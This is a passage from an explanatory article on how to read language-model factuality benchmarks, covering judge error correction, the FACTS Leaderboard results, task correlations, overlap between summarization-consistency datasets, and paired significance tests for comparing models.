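If the true rate of contradiction-free answers is 60%, the observed rate is 0.823 × 0.60 + 0.217 × 0.40, or 58%. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate is 52%. A true difference of ten points between two models therefore appears as six. In general, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for this judge.

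The coverage verdict shrinks differences even more. The judge correctly classified only 64.2% of the answers that people found sufficiently complete, and 82.6% of those they found incomplete. If two models gave sufficiently complete answers 60% and 50% of the time, their measured rates would be about 45% and 41%. On SimpleQA, people disagreed with the judge on only two of 300 grades, so a ten-point difference stays close to ten points. A small lead on FACTS Multimodal may therefore reflect as large a difference between models as a bigger lead on SimpleQA.

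Solving the formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction also increases the margin of error. For the no-contradiction verdict, a margin of three points either way becomes five, before allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's answers, which is probably untrue. For Grok 4 Fast, the formula converts an observed no-contradiction rate of 22.0% into a true rate of 0.5%, which would mean that nearly every answer contained a contradiction. More likely, the judge was stricter with this model's answers than with the answers used to test the judge, perhaps because this model's were longer or had a different style. The o3 score on FACTS Grounding suggests the same problem, because it is below the minimum that the judges'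 average error rates allow.

Unequal errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 60%, but the judge detects 78% of the contradictions in one model's answers and only 68% in the other's. The observed rates would be 58% and 62%. This false difference of 4 percentage points is twice the gap in overall accuracy between Gemini 3 Pro (46.1%) and GPT-5 (44.1%) on FACTS Multimodal.

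### The FACTS Leaderboard

FACTS Multimodal is one of four tasks in the FACTS Leaderboard, along with Parametric, Search and Grounding. The four tasks have 7,229 items in total, and 3,513 of these are public. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, keeps the rest private and runs all the tests. The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the four tasks.

FACTS Search has four sets of questions. People wrote 328 questions whose answers don't appear on the first page of search results. Another 932 replace a name with a description, as in the question about Yoko Ono's spouse. A further 268 combine information from several Wikipedia articles, for example to find the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The remaining 356 follow links in Google's database of facts, for example to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

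Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to filter out easy questions. They dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. They also dropped every question based on several articles if a Gemini model could answer it with search. This may put Gemini models at a disadvantage, although Gemini 3 Pro still came first. It averaged 3.4 searches per question, fewer than most other models, while o3 averaged 4.6.

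The table gives the December 2025 results for seven of the 15 models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 (1) | 69.0 (4) | 46.1 (2) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 (2) | 74.2 (1) | 46.9 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 (3) | 69.6 (3) | 44.1 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) |
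| o3 | 52.0 (5) | 36.2 (14) | 39.9 (8) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 (6) | 62.1 (5) | 39.2 (9) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 (8) | 69.9 (2) | 41.0 (6) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 (12) | 58.3 (7) | 41.5 (5) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) |

The FACTS Scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less than two points apart, but o3 scores 15 points higher on Search and 34 points lower on Grounding. The FACTS Score is an average, so it wouldn't help a company choose between them. A company that wants a model to answer from its own documents should choose differently from one that wants a research assistant.

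By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a FACTS Score of 67.7, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. GPT-5.2 led Grounding with 76.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal with 46.9%. These results predate Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The new leader's FACTS Score is about a point lower than Gemini 3 Pro's was in December. It scored about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on both Search and Parametric, where the newsletter gives it 78.9% on Parametric. Since its average is 67.7, its Grounding and Multimodal scores combined must have been about nine points lower. Google's previous upgrade, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, followed a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's announcement of the suite highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro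 on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. On Grounding, however, the share of failed answers rose from 25.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the average hides

The Spearman correlations between the four tasks, calculated from the published scores of all 15 models, provide little support for the idea that factuality is a single ability. If it were, models that did well on one task would usually do well on the others.

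| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grounding and Multimodal | 0.54 |
| Multimodal and Parametric | 0.54 |
| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 |
| Parametric and Search | 0.23 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.04 |
| Multimodal and Search | −0.10 |

With 15 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant, and even the two highest are only just above that. All 15 are commercial models from four companies, and adding much weaker models would probably raise the correlations. But a developer choosing among the leading models can't assume that a good score on one task predicts a good score on another.

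The plain average also gives some tasks more influence than others. Parametric scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while Search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%, so differences in Parametric scores move the average more. The FACTS Score ranking correlates at 0.92 with the Parametric ranking and only 0.37 with the Search ranking, so the leaderboard mostly ranks models by how many facts they can recall without help.

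If models were ordered by average rank instead of average score, GPT-5 would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 mini would rise from twelfth to eighth. Neither method is correct for every purpose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are practically tied on average score, since the published margins of error for the four tasks imply a margin of about 1.2 points for each model's average.

Similar accuracy scores on a single task can also hide differences between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same accuracy on FACTS Multimodal, but GPT-5 passed the no-contradiction check more often (64.7% against 57.3%), while Gemini 3 Pro had higher coverage (68.4% against 59.9%). GPT-5 would suit a user who wants fewer false statements, and Gemini 3 Pro would suit one who wants more complete answers.

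The tasks in a suite may also share biases. A Gemini model is the only judge for Parametric and Search and one of two for Grounding, and Gemini models led all four tasks in the December 2025 results. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 as judges, and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence against a bias towards Gemini models on that task, where the judge only compares short answers, but it doesn't rule out such a bias when the answers are long.

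### Benchmarks that reuse the same data

A metric that leads on several benchmarks may have been scored on the same examples more than once. For example, a series of later benchmarks reuse FRANK's summaries.

| Benchmark | What it reuses | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 671 summaries from FRANK | Error types become yes-or-no labels |
| AggreFact | FRANK, SummEval, MNBM and six other datasets | Duplicates removed and some labels corrected |
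| LLM-AggreFact | Summaries by the newest models in AggreFact | Nine other datasets added |
| ClearFacts | A sample from all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact | Labels corrected and three datasets added |

Some benchmarks overlap more than others. AggreFact supplies two of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, so it accounts for 18% of a checker's LLM-AggreFact average. Of the 1,749 items that Seo and colleagues sampled, 1,094 (63%) came from the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, but only 194 (11%) came from AggreFact. A checker that leads on both LLM-AggreFact and ClearFacts has therefore done well twice on much the same material. TRUE and ClearFacts have far less in common, so a good result on both is stronger evidence of a checker's ability.

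Differences between two benchmarks' results are easier to explain when both use the same texts. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place after the relabelling, and this can't be due to new documents because both rankings used the same ones.

The overlap can occur within a single benchmark. TRUE includes FRANK, MNBM and SummEval as separate datasets. Tang and colleagues found conflicting labels for 100 summaries, of which 98 were in both FRANK and MNBM and two were in both FRANK and SummEval. If a summary appears in two of TRUE's datasets with opposite labels, any metric that classifies it the same way both times will be marked wrong once. TRUE uses less than a third of FRANK, so it probably contains only some of these conflicts.

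The same dataset can also have different labels in different benchmarks. Polytope, a set of annotated summaries, is part of both SummaC and AggreFact. For AggreFact, Tang and colleagues changed its labels so that summaries whose only faults are additions, omissions or repetitions count as consistent. A metric can therefore score differently on Polytope in the two benchmarks, even though the summaries are the same.

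ExpertQA is the hardest dataset for checkers in both LLM-AggreFact and AttributionBench. Because both results come from the same dataset, they may reflect its documents and labels rather than a general difficulty with experts' questions.

### How to make a fair comparison

Published scores can help a developer find a few good candidates. Choosing between them requires a new test under the same conditions:

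1. Choose items that resemble the intended use, and give all of them to every candidate.
2. Fix the prompt, the search tool and settings such as the amount of reasoning. For a metric, also fix the threshold in advance.
3. Use the same judge and the same version of the benchmark for every candidate, and publish both.
4. Have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each candidate separately, without seeing those verdicts.
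5. Compare the candidates item by item with a paired significance test.
6. Report the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers as well as the overall score.

A benchmark's version matters when comparing scores, because changes to the benchmark can move scores more than a new model does. For example, the top score on FACTS Grounding fell from 83.6% (Google DeepMind, 2024) to 74.2% after the judges changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and Epoch AI withdrew its old SimpleQA Verified scores after changing the prompt.

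Model settings also affect scores. Cheng and colleagues report 74.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on Search in one table and 69.8% in another. Only the first table labels the model as the "Thinking" version, which may explain the difference.

The choice of prompt can determine whether a language model looks useful as a judge. On CNN/DM summaries from the newest models in AggreFact, Tang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's balanced accuracy at 66.2% when they asked for a yes-or-no verdict, 49.7% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 48.0% when they asked for a score from 0 to 100. Using the same prompt for every language model is fair, but if they are compared with a trained checker, the prompt should also be a good one. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples improved 11 of 12 language models, and o1 with these examples had the highest score of all the checkers.

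Paired tests compare candidates question by question, which is possible when all of them answered the same questions. Suppose model A gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 670. Whether this lead is convincing depends on how many questions only one of the two models gets right.

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 470 |
| Only A right | 70 | 230 |
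| Only B right | 40 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 260 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the similar models, the statistic is 900/110, or 8.2, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. For the dissimilar models, it is 900/430, or 2.1, so A's lead could well be chance. A test that ignores the pairing would give about 2.1 in both cases and miss a real difference between the similar models.

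For statistics such as balanced accuracy or ROC AUC, Tang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws a sample of items from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates both metrics' scores on it. After thousands of repetitions, the share of samples in which the higher-scoring metric loses its lead indicates how uncertain the result is. If several items come from the same document, the researcher should draw them together, because a difficult document affects all of them. A leaderboard with 15 models has 105 pairs, so about five pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good.

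Abstentions can matter more than any of these tests. On FACTS Parametric, o4 mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini (20.4% compared with 16.0%), but it gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions, while GPT-5 mini did so for about 16%. The gap is this large because GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and o4 mini declined only 10.5%.
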